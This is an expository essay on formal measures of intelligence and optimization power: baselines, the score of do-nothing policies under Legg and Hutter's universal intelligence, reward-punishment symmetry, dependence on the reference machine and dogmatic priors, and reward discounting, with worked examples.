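An investor has $1,000,000 and ten options. Leaving the money alone keeps it safe with a probability of 99%, and each of the other nine options is certain to lose it. The reward is 1 for keeping the money and 0 for losing it, so leaving it alone has an expected reward of 0.99. No policy does better in this environment, so an investor who does nothing gets the highest possible score when measured by expected reward.

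The investor's optimization power is only about 0.01 bits, because the default chance of keeping the money is 99%. Nobody in this position could score more, since losing the money scores 0 and no outcome is better than keeping it. Whenever the best outcome is likely by default, the highest possible score is low, however much a system does to secure that outcome. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI would score slightly less than 1 bit even if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin still exists.

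Some people think low credit for inaction is correct. One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* writes that turning $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves a higher score than having $1,000,000 and doing nothing, even though both end with the same wealth. The commenter proposed changing the review's utility-based variant to measure utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. The reply was that this would mean dividing by zero, because the variant divides by the default's expected utility above the reference point, which is zero when the default is itself the reference point. Other reference points would avoid this but could produce negative scores.

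The commenter's intuition is sound if the score is supposed to show how much someone changed. It is less convincing as a judgment of how well the investor chose, since the investor had nine ways to go wrong and avoided them all. A different baseline can reward that:

| Baseline | Chance of keeping the money | Bits for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the money alone | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Leave it alone half the time, otherwise pick a scheme | 0.495 | 1.01 |
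| Pick one of the ten options at random | 0.099 | 3.34 |

The second row might suit a world in which half of all investors fall for a scheme. The random baseline in the third row gives the most credit for restraint, but it gives the same credit to an empty box wired to send the null action, if that action leaves the money alone. The box avoids the schemes because it can't do anything else. Expected reward doesn't distinguish the box from an agent that shows restraint in this environment either, since both have a value of 0.99.

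### Knowing what to leave out of the baseline

A default baseline requires imagining the world without the system's efforts but otherwise unchanged. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) doubts there is a general way to do this without already knowing where the agent is.

In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will get to the airport, but not which way the friend will turn at any intersection. To measure the friend's optimization power, one could rank outcomes by how soon the car reaches the airport and use a driver who turns at random as the baseline. If there are ten intersections with three exits each, and only one route gets them there on time, the random driver succeeds on average once in 59,049 trips, so arriving on time scores about 16 bits.

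Demski finds this notion useful but the baseline rather artificial, because it doesn't match what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, because the friend knows the way and is trying to get there. If he is 99% sure of it, the drive scores about 0.01 bits under his actual beliefs, the same as the investor who left the money alone. To get 16 bits, he has to ignore the fact that a capable person is driving but still use what he knows about the streets and the car.

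Demski grants that it is often clear how to do this, but an algorithm for doing it in general would probably need an "agency detector" that marks the agent's boundary, so that the rest of the calculation can leave out the details inside it. On this view, the measure can be used to check an agent that someone has already found, but not to find agents.

The circle drawn around the system also determines what counts as doing nothing. If it contains only the investor, the baseline includes the bank and its guards, so the money is safe by default. If it also contains the bank, the baseline has to leave out the guards' work, and the money may well disappear. The same uneventful year then scores several bits of optimization. Someone still has to decide whether the guards' work belongs to the system or to its surroundings.

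Another version of the worry that full knowledge of a system would lower its score appears in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One participant finds it odd for the amount of optimization in the world to depend on baselines, because they consist of alternatives to the actual world, which exist only in the mind.

The participant who introduced the robot replies that its 11 bits come from the difference between the actual room and the room without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot. Becoming more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the robot's score. Learning more about the actual world can move our estimate of it either closer to a fixed baseline or further away, so the score need not shrink to zero as knowledge grows. Anyone who dislikes talk of imagined worlds can run a controlled experiment instead, recording what happens in a messy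 room with the robot and then in the same room, set up again, without it.

Another participant thinks a baseline is unavoidable. Measures described as having no baseline are equivalent to some choice of baseline, and only appear objective. Sometimes the choice is well justified, for example when all outcomes are known to be equally possible.

The experiment answers the complaint that baselines are imaginary well, although estimating a probability as small as 1/2,048 would take many thousands of runs without the robot. It doesn't resolve Demski's difficulty, because the experimenter still has to know that the robot is what to remove. This is easy with a robot but much harder with an economy or natural selection.

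### Why inaction has a positive Υ

Υ doesn't need a default baseline, but a policy that does nothing can still score above zero. In Legg and Hutter's example of a complex but easy environment, the reward is always maximal, so every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

This environment ensures that the do-nothing policy has a positive Υ, but much simpler environments also ensure this. For example, an environment could ignore the agent's actions and give a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so every policy would receive a total reward of 1. If specifying this environment takes 10 bits, it adds 2^-10, or about 0.001, to every policy's Υ.

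Legg and Hutter make a similar point about an agent that acts at random, which they consider the least intelligent of all agents that aren't trying to do badly. It can't exploit even the simplest regularities, so its Υ is low. But its value is high in some environments, because they give high rewards whatever the agent does.

The do-nothing policy and the random agent can score differently. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from the one before. A policy that never changes its action earns nothing there, while a random agent with two actions earns about half the available reward. If the environment instead rewards repeating an action, the do-nothing policy earns all the available reward and the random agent still earns about half. Which of them has the higher Υ depends on the weights that the reference machine assigns to all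 such environments. Leike and Hutter prove that the reference machine can be chosen so that inaction is the best policy.

Rewards that every policy receives add the same amount to every Υ, so they don't affect the ranking. But because of these rewards, a positive Υ is not evidence of any intelligence, and an Υ twice as high as another doesn't indicate twice the ability.

### Environments in which actions matter

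One repair is to leave such environments out, as José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe did when they designed an "anytime" intelligence test, which gives more reliable results the longer it runs. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues summarize the theory behind it in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. They point out that "always output the same observation and reward" is a highly probable environment on many reference machines, since a short program can specify it. All agents do equally well there, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The same is true of an environment that gives observations and rewards at random.

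The test therefore requires that the agent's actions can affect its rewards at every point. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) defines this formally for environments without chance. An environment is sensitive to rewards within n actions if, after any sequence of actions, there are two continuations of the same length, at most n actions, that give different total rewards. Not every action has to affect the rewards. An agent may get stuck in a "hole" after a bad move, as long as it can get out or at least obtain different rewards inside.

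This rule excludes environments that give every policy the same reward, but it also excludes some that test caution. An environment fails the rule if one wrong move can lead to a state where nothing the agent does makes any difference. A policy that refrains from acting when it should therefore gets no credit for avoiding such mistakes.

The second requirement concerns the rewards. If all rewards are positive, an agent's total may rise because it behaves well or only because it has had more time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and use the average reward per interaction. They also want environments to be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0. This excludes benevolent environments, where random behaviour earns more reward than punishment, and hostile ones, where it earns less. Generating environments freely and then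 discarding the unsuitable ones would take a great deal of computation or even be impossible to compute, so they construct a class of environments that has these properties from the start.

Balance ensures that the random agent scores zero in each environment, but not necessarily that the do-nothing policy does. Suppose an environment has two actions and gives a reward of 1 for the null action and −1 for the other. The environment is balanced, and the agent's actions always matter, yet the do-nothing policy gets the maximum reward in every cycle. If the rewards were reversed, it would get the minimum. Its overall score is zero only if the test gives equal weight to both versions.

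### Pairing each environment with its opposite

Legg and Veness's AIQ test creates such a pairing with the bit that can reverse a program's rewards. They credit Hernández-Orallo and Dowe with the idea of using zero as the baseline for random agents. They also ran every sampled program twice, once with each setting of the bit. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* explains that errors in the two results tend to cancel, which makes the estimate more precise. For the do-nothing policy, the two results cancel exactly if the environment involves no chance.

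*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) applies the same technique to Υ itself. It allows rewards between −1 and 1, with negative rewards as punishments, and includes only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

They then define an opposite, or dual, for every environment and every agent. An environment's dual is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent's dual acts as the agent would if it saw every reward with its sign reversed. In the dual environment, these two reversals cancel out, so the dual agent does exactly what the original agent did in the original environment but receives the opposite rewards. If the original pair produced a total reward of 0.3, the dual pair produces −0.3.

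One could also create punishments by subtracting 1 from every reward, but this doesn't preserve the limits on total reward and can change what an agent should do if it can quit. Alexander and Hutter compare a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars with another that always pays between −1 and 0. A player should never quit the first but should quit the second immediately.

The opposite rewards cancel in Υ only if each environment has the same weight as its dual, which an ordinary reference machine doesn't guarantee. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a machine to guarantee this, given a suitable way to encode histories. Every program must start with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it reverses the sign of every past reward before passing the history to the program, then reverses the sign of the reward the program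 outputs. Swapping the keywords turns any environment into its dual without changing the program's length, so both have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

On such a machine, the Υ of an agent's dual is the negative of the agent's Υ. In each environment, the dual agent earns the negative of what the original agent earns in that environment's dual. An environment and its dual have equal weight, and Υ sums over all environments, including the duals, so the two agents' sums contain the same terms with opposite signs.

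An agent that ignores rewards, such as the do-nothing policy, is its own dual, because changing the signs of the rewards doesn't change its behavior. Its Υ therefore equals its own negative, so it must be 0. If the do-nothing policy gets 0.3 by luck in some environment, it gets −0.3 in the dual environment, and the two cancel because they have the same weight. The environment that always gives the maximum reward is no longer a problem either, because its dual always gives the minimum.

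Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that any measure of average performance should have this symmetry. Their premise is that an agent and its dual shouldn't have the same score unless that score is 0, since one seeks rewards as ingeniously as the other seeks punishments. They then consider a third agent that flips a coin at the start of each episode and acts as the original agent on heads and as the dual on tails. Its score should be the average of their two scores. The third agent's dual is the same agent with heads and tails swapped. The swap shouldn't affect the score, so the third agent and its dual should have the same score, which must be 0 by the premise. The scores of the original agent and its dual therefore average 0, so one is minus the other. Alexander and Hutter call this natural and reasonable but don't claim it is an absolute law.

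The symmetry also gives some capable systems a score of 0. A program that finds the shortest way out of any maze it observes, but ignores rewards, does very well in mazes that reward it for reaching the exit and equally badly in mazes that punish it for doing so. On a symmetric machine, it has the same Υ as a program that never moves. This makes sense if intelligence means finding out what an environment rewards, but the score no longer distinguishes skill at a fixed task from doing nothing.

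Agents that reliably collect punishments have a negative Υ. Alexander and Hutter also discuss using the absolute value of Υ. Someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test has done something as hard as getting every answer right, and may have done it deliberately. They regard Υ as a valid measure of performance, and its absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme. The do-nothing policy scores 0 on both.

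Without the symmetry, zero can fall anywhere relative to agents' scores. Alexander and Hutter note that one can choose a machine that gives every agent a positive Υ, by putting most of the weight on a simple environment that gives every agent a total reward of 1. If that environment has a weight of 1/2, all the others together have a weight of at most 1/2, so even an agent that did as badly as possible in them couldn't score below zero.

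On a symmetric machine, Υ can give the investor and the empty box different scores. Suppose the choice comes up every year with fresh money. Each year brings a reward for keeping the money or an equal punishment for losing it, and the amounts shrink over time so that the total stays bounded. The box collects mostly rewards in this environment and mostly punishments in the dual environment, where losing the money is rewarded and keeping it is punished, so its two totals cancel. An investor who learns from the rewards would continue to leave the money alone in the first environment but would soon start choosing schemes in the second, and so could end with a positive total in both.

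## A reference machine that makes inaction the best policy

A policy that does nothing scores exactly 0 on a symmetric reference machine, but Legg and Hutter's definition of Υ allows any universal computer as the reference machine. On some of these computers, the same policy scores almost as high as any policy can.

### What a change of machine can alter

Legg and Hutter defend the free choice of reference machine with a simulation argument. If U and V are universal computers, some program q makes V behave like U. Adding q to the front of a program that describes an environment on U makes it describe the same environment on V, so the environment's complexity on V exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q. The same argument with U and V exchanged limits the difference in the other direction. Both limits are the same for every environment, however complex.

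The choice of machine matters little for prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that a predictor that weights hypotheses by program length makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits. Changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant, which is negligible over an infinite sequence. According to the 2026 paper *Realism about the external world*, theorists in this field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

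Υ's ranking of two agents doesn't have this protection. One extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, and that can change which agent scores higher.

### Three worlds and a button

Suppose that cycle k can pay a reward of 2^(−k), so the total never exceeds 1, and that in each cycle the agent either presses a button or waits. World A always pays. World C pays only in cycles in which the agent presses. World D pays nothing in the first cycle and pays for waiting from the second cycle on, but a single press at any time ends all reward. (The letters stand for "always", "click" and "don't".)

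A simple learner waits in the first cycle. If it gets a reward, it keeps waiting. Otherwise, it presses in every later cycle. In C it misses the first reward of 1/2 and gets the rest, which also total 1/2. In D it presses in the second cycle and gets nothing.

| World | Learner earns | Do-nothing policy earns | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
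| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| D | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Leaving all other worlds aside, the learner scores 0.625 on machine 1 and the do-nothing policy scores 0.5625. On machine 2, the learner scores 0.5625 and the do-nothing policy scores 0.625. The machines differ only in how many bits they need to specify C and D. Machine 1 needs 2 bits for C and 3 for D, while machine 2 needs 3 for C and 2 for D.

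Better learning can't remove the dependence on the machine. After a first cycle of waiting without reward, C and D have identical histories, so no learner can tell them apart before its second choice. Pressing then forfeits all reward in D, while waiting again loses another 1/4 in C. The best policy on machine 1 is to press from the start, which scores 0.75, while the best on machine 2 is to wait for two cycles and press only if neither gives a reward, which scores 0.656.

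Doing nothing is therefore not the best policy on either machine. The patient learner does better on machine 2 because the reward in the second cycle reveals whether the world is D, so the learner can then press safely in C. Inaction would be the best policy only on a machine with more extreme weights or with traps that waiting doesn't reveal.

### Hibbard's constraint

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, uses extreme weights. He proves that for any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, some reference machine gives every policy π a score in this range:

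V(π, μ) / 2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ) / 2 + ε

On the machine built in the proof, the one-bit program "1" computes μ, so μ has a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary machine would. With n = 7, all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/256, which is small enough for a margin of 0.01. The machine is still universal because it can run any program that is preceded by eight zeros.

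If μ is a world that gives reward only for waiting, the do-nothing policy scores at least 0.5 on this machine and no policy reaches 0.51. Hibbard concludes that the measure is unbiased only if the machine is constrained. Legg and Hutter had discussed limiting the machine's complexity, but only as one possible approach.

He adds that even AIXI can fail to rank first. One can list everything AIXI might do in its first n steps, then build an environment that gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives a chosen rival the maximum. If most of the available reward falls within those steps, and a reference machine gives this environment half the total weight, the rival can outscore AIXI.

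Less contrived reference machines also concentrate the score on relatively few environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet an agent's Υ depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Hibbard notes that lucky early choices in a few simple environments can therefore outweigh good choices in many difficult ones.

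Hibbard's machine distorts the score but would do limited harm to an agent that used it to form expectations. AIXI with these weights would begin by waiting. If no reward came, it would rule out the favoured world and go on learning about the others.

### Weights that experience never corrects

An agent's prior is the set of weights it gives to environments before it has observed anything. Leike and Hutter found a prior that can persist through any amount of experience. They call it a dogmatic prior.

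The construction starts from an ordinary machine and the mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi) of all its environments. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Then define one more environment, ν, which produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ would for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic mixture is

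ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

Every environment keeps a positive weight in ξ′, so it is a legitimate universal mixture and corresponds to a choice of machine.

They prove that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. If a history is consistent with π, and the expected future reward of π under ξ after that history exceeds ε, then the action π prescribes is the *only* optimal action under ξ′.

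The proof relies on ν and ξ predicting the same things while the agent follows π, so no observation changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent's belief stays at about 99% for ν and 1% for ξ. If it continues to follow π, it expects more than 0.01, by assumption. If it deviates, it gets 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so it can expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore always expects less from deviating, even if deviating would in fact bring the maximum reward.

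World D lacked this feature because its reward in the second cycle distinguished it from C. An agent can discover that ν is not its true environment only by deviating from π, and it expects deviating to be disastrous.

Under the condition on expected reward, the agent may deviate from π once its expected reward from following π falls to ε or below, because it then has little to lose. But in Leike and Hutter's discounted version of Υ, rewards after some cycle k contribute very little, and only finitely many histories are possible before then. One can therefore choose ε small enough that the agent never deviates from π in those first k cycles. AIXI with this prior then earns almost exactly what π earns in every environment.

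AIXI can therefore perform worse than random guessing. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

### Consequences for Υ and AIXI

For any computable policy and any margin, some reference machine puts that policy's Υ within the margin of the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter's example is "do nothing". If rewards count for only a finite number of cycles, some machine makes inaction the only optimal behaviour during those cycles, and another gives all policies the same score. Programs for the second machine begin with a string of bits that flips some of the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, every action leads to the same results.

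AIXI can do badly in two ways. If one builds AIXI on a dogmatic machine and measures it on an ordinary one, its score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a measuring machine that puts it at a disadvantage. For example, the measuring machine could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment whose reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always 1 otherwise. AIXI and any other policy that always takes that first action would then score at most 0.001, while any policy that never takes it would score at least 0.999.

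Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in all environments and better in one. A policy that did would rank higher on every machine, whatever the weights. Given two policies with different values in some environment, they construct an environment that first reproduces a history after which the two act differently, and then gives reward forever after the action of whichever policy one wants to favor. So for any such pair, one machine ranks the first policy higher and another ranks the second higher. If we kept only the claims that hold for every machine, as is customary for theorems about complexity, no ranking by Υ would be left.

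Leike and Hutter call Υ "entirely subjective" and AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. This seems right if people may use any universal machine. How serious a problem this is in practice depends on whether there is a good reason to rule out the bad machines.

### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs look contrived, so an obvious reply is to use a natural one. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to define "natural" mathematically, and suggests that unnatural computers are hard for other computers to imitate. His example uses a random string of a million bits. On an ordinary computer, the probability that a random program prints this string is about 2^(−1,000,000). On a computer altered to print it whenever the program is "0", the probability is above 1/2. The altered computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary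 one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the altered one.

Müller then imagines a random walk that moves from each universal computer to others it can imitate. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure how natural each computer is without relying on any particular machine. He proves that no such stable distribution exists for the set of all computers. Some restricted sets do have one, but systematically relabelling a set's outputs gives another set that is just as good. Müller argues that this ambiguity will make any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine fail.

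A dogmatic machine might also pass a test of this kind. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. They object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. By their figures, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the program mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the policy π, and "do nothing" is about as short as a policy description gets. The dogma of inaction is much easier to describe than Müller's million random bits, so only a strict limit on program length would exclude it.

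Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and that the order of their simple example agents would depend little on which natural machine was chosen. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness accept that no canonical machine exists. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would do the same for logical rules. Legg and Veness call the sensible ranking in their AIQ test only one data point, but find it encouraging that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. Their result is evidence that an ordinary machine can work, but it is not evidence that two ordinary machines would agree. Vadinský later found that the number of available actions can change the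 ranking, which gives some reason to doubt that they would.

Alexander and Hutter propose reward-punishment symmetry as an additional requirement, in answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what makes a reference machine desirable. Symmetry prevents inaction from getting a positive score. But their method can make any machine symmetric, so many different symmetric machines remain.

### Restricting the environments

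Another reply is to exclude the traps from the sum. Hibbard proposes using only environments whose number of internal states falls between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Hibbard thinks complex environments may deserve more weight anyway. He argues that Occam's razor applies to choosing between answers, while the environments in Υ are questions, and longer questions are harder.

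Hibbard also shows that restricting the class of environments doesn't determine how to weight them. If all environments of the same size have equal weight and none returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Each state is new to the agent, and every reward is equally common in that state across the class, so past experience doesn't help. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future. He therefore suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, which would make them more like the physical world.

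Leike and Hutter's results also apply to many smaller classes, provided one can reweight the environments freely. The dogmatic prior can keep an agent in any loop that brings some reward. One exception is a class of environments in which every mistake is reversible. If the agent also looks further and further ahead, maximizing expected reward eventually leads it to do as well as possible, whatever weights it started with. This result covers only long-run performance, so the agent's score counted from the first cycle can still depend on the reference machine.

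*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, of eight notions of optimality, only asymptotic optimality, which concerns long-run performance, is both objective and non-trivial. A policy is asymptotically optimal in an environment if its expected future reward approaches the best still available. Some agents achieve this by exploring more than AIXI does. But the criterion doesn't penalize an agent for reward it has already forfeited. In world D, no policy can earn anything after the hasty learner presses the button, so the learner counts as asymptotically optimal.

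### Accepting that Υ is relative

Alexander and Hutter suggest that Υ's dependence on the reference machine could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. This view is coherent, and it makes Υ a family of measures with different purposes. But then anyone who claims that one agent is more intelligent than another has to specify the machine and justify choosing it.

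Research from 2025 and 2026 has clarified the problem but hasn't singled out a machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers the question of which machines are natural. A class of machines with desirable properties for prediction can't allow arbitrary weights, which rules out classes that are too permissive but doesn't identify the right one.

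*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their preferred languages by using interpreters, and the theory would include the effect of those interpreters explicitly. If the common machine can run the constructions used in the proofs with short interpreters, the exact choice of machine matters little for the paper's results. But those results are bounds for prediction, which a small constant weakens only slightly, whereas one bit was enough to reverse a ranking in the three worlds.

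Researchers also disagree about whether to weight environments by simplicity at all. Genewein and colleagues say that the universal prior is not arbitrary because it follows from first principles. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for Υ. Even if Genewein and colleagues are right, a preference for simple environments doesn't determine which machine should be used to measure simplicity.

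### Choosing a machine and choosing a baseline

Optimization power has a similar weakness, because it depends on the choice of baseline distribution. But for a fixed preference ordering, no baseline can make a worse result score more bits than a better one. The outcomes at least as good as the better result are all among those at least as good as the worse one, so their total probability can't be higher. Changing the reference machine, by contrast, can reverse the ranking of any two policies that differ in value.

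This advantage disappears once we average bits over chance outcomes. In the earlier game that pays 0, 0.9 or 1, the player who gets 1 in 60% of games averages more bits than the player who always gets 0.9 if the three payoffs are equally likely at baseline. Changing the baseline probabilities to 0.49, 0.01 and 0.5 reverses the ranking, as a change of weights did with the three worlds. The player who always gets 0.9 then averages 0.97 bits, and the other averages 0.6.

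Evidence can help us choose a default baseline, as in the experiment with the tidying robot, but no similar experiment shows how much weight a world of type D deserves among all computable worlds. Legg and Veness point out that a sufficiently complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be weighted roughly by its real-world likelihood. Observation could then guide the choice of machine too, but Υ would measure how well a policy does in a world like ours.

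## A short-sighted agent on a playground slide

A policy earns rewards over time, so anyone who scores it has to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with an environment modelled on a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which pays 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, which pays nothing. In the cycle after a climb the agent slides back down whatever it does, and this pays 2^(−k) for that cycle's k. Here the action in cycle k earns the reward of cycle k, and the first cycle is k = 1. (Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, which halves every total below but changes no comparison.)

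A short-sighted agent maximizes only the next reward. At the bottom, resting earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle k and climbing earns 0, so the agent rests forever. Its total is 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. An agent that plans two cycles ahead alternates between climbing and sliding and collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, the highest total any policy can achieve.

An agent that acts at random falls between the two. Let B be its expected total if it starts at the bottom in cycle 1, and T its expected total if it starts at the top. Each cycle of delay halves all later rewards, so

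B = ½ (1/32 + B/2) + ½ (T/2)

T = 1/2 + B/2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives B = 9/64 + 3B/8, so B = 9/40, or 0.225. The short-sighted agent gets 0.0625, so acting at random earns 3.6 times as much. If resting is the null action, the short-sighted agent acts the same as the do-nothing policy, and an observer who watched only the slide couldn't tell them apart.

### Agents that remember and plan

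Legg and Hutter use a sequence of simple agents to check whether Υ ranks agents sensibly, and the slide is the last step. The "basic" agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest estimated next reward 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Almost every environment has some regularity such a table can capture, so the basic agent should score higher than a random one.

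The "two-back" agent keeps the same kind of table for its last two actions, observations and rewards. It can therefore do well in the environment that rewards changing one's action, where the basic agent fails because it doesn't relate an action to the one before. On the slide, both the basic and two-back agents still choose to rest. The "two-forward" agent climbs because it maximizes the sum of the next two estimated rewards. Each agent generalizes the previous one, and Legg and Hutter conclude that each should have a higher Υ than the one before.

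The agents act at random 10% of the time, which changes their results slightly. If their estimates are right from the start, the short-sighted agent sometimes climbs by accident and earns 0.082 instead of 0.0625. The same randomness lowers the two-forward agent's earnings from 0.333 to 0.324.

The ranking is plausible but unproven. A table with more history takes longer to fill, and an agent can lose a lot of reward while filling it. Leike and Hutter also showed that no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so the two-forward agent must do worse than the two-back agent in some environment. Its higher Υ depends on such environments having little weight. Legg and Hutter add that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish which has the higher score.

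### The same play in bits

We can calculate optimization power on the slide by using random action as the baseline and ranking outcomes by total reward at the time of scoring.

| Length of episode | Rester's total | Rester's bits | Planner's total | Planner's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 1/32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cycles | 3/64 | 0.42 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 cycles | 15/256 | 0.09 | 5/16 | 2 |

After four cycles, the only way to have done worse than resting throughout is to have rested three times and then climbed. A random agent does this with probability 1/16, so it does at least as well as the rester with probability 15/16, which gives the rester 0.09 bits. The planner gets the best possible total. A random agent matches it only by climbing both times it is at the bottom, which happens with probability 1/4.

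Which agent looks stronger therefore depends on when they are scored. After one cycle, the planner is at the top of the slide and has gained nothing, while the rester gets the highest score available. Ranking "at the top with nothing" above "at the bottom with 1/32" would give the planner the bit instead, but that ranking already includes a forecast of what being at the top will be worth.

The planner's score also grows by one bit every two cycles, reaching 10 bits after 20 cycles. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* finds this kind of growth strange, because a machine that scores 3 bits for solving a small puzzle would seem to get stronger if it ran twice and scored 6 in total. The commenter suggests dividing by the number of runs. On the slide, dividing by the number of cycles gives the planner half a bit per cycle whenever the number of cycles is even, while the rester's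 figure shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer.

An agent that can decide when to stop acting can raise its score by stopping while its average reward is high. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) describes an agent that acts fast and at random until its average reward is positive, then stops. In a balanced environment, where random action earns zero on average, this agent can expect an average reward of about 0.58 if the only rewards are 1 and −1. Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to count fewer of the agent's cycles the longer it has been idle, so an agent that stops for good ends up with a score of zero.

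### Discounting and its horizon

Υ avoids the problem of when to stop by adding up rewards forever. Legg and Hutter considered and dropped the usual discount, called geometric, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i for some γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away. Such an agent plans 20 cycles ahead, which is its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

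Other definitions of the horizon give different numbers. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) counts the cycles until only half the total weight remains, which takes about 14 cycles at γ = 0.95. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an adjustable threshold for how much weight to neglect, and neglecting 1% gives a horizon of 90 cycles. Under all of these definitions, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. A lemma that Leike and Hutter use implies that, at γ = 0.95, two policies that act alike for the first 90 cycles differ in value by less than 1% in every environment, whatever they do afterwards.

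A taller slide shows why a constant horizon is a problem. Suppose resting always gives a reward of 1/16 and sliding always gives a reward of 1, but the ladder has several rungs, and climbing each one takes a cycle with no reward. The discount determines whether the climb is worthwhile.

| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Tallest ladder worth climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cycles | 3 rungs |
| 0.9 | 10 cycles | 8 rungs |
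| 0.95 | 20 cycles | 10 rungs |
| 0.99 | 100 cycles | 13 rungs |

On a ladder of 14 rungs, climbing and sliding earns an average of 1/15 per cycle, more than resting does. Yet an agent with any of these discounts would rest, which is why Legg and Hutter reject a fixed horizon. They write that geometric discounting has only turned the question of how to weigh near and distant rewards into a parameter, and they want a single definition of intelligence, not a range that varies with γ. Hutter had already called it "an illusion" that discounting avoids an arbitrary horizon.

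Dropping the discount creates other difficulties. Hutter imagines an agent that gets nothing until it first takes a certain action, and then gets a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it does so in cycle k. An agent with a fixed lifetime should wait until its last cycle, but one that lives forever and always waits for something better gets nothing. A moving horizon, as in chess programs that always look the same number of moves ahead, doesn't help. An agent that looks two cycles ahead plans to wait now and act in the next cycle, but it makes the same plan every cycle and so never acts.

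One solution is to weight rewards by roughly 1/k² instead of γ^k. The agent's horizon then grows, and in cycle k it looks about k cycles ahead. Hutter, and later Legg and Hutter, find this appealing because people of age k seem to plan for perhaps the next k years, and because it doesn't require choosing a time scale in advance.

### Removing the horizon or moving it

Legg and Hutter consider their own solution, the bound on total reward, simpler and more general. Discounting keeps the sum finite and sets a preference between early and late rewards. The bound keeps the sum finite directly, and the preference is "already factored in" to the rewards.

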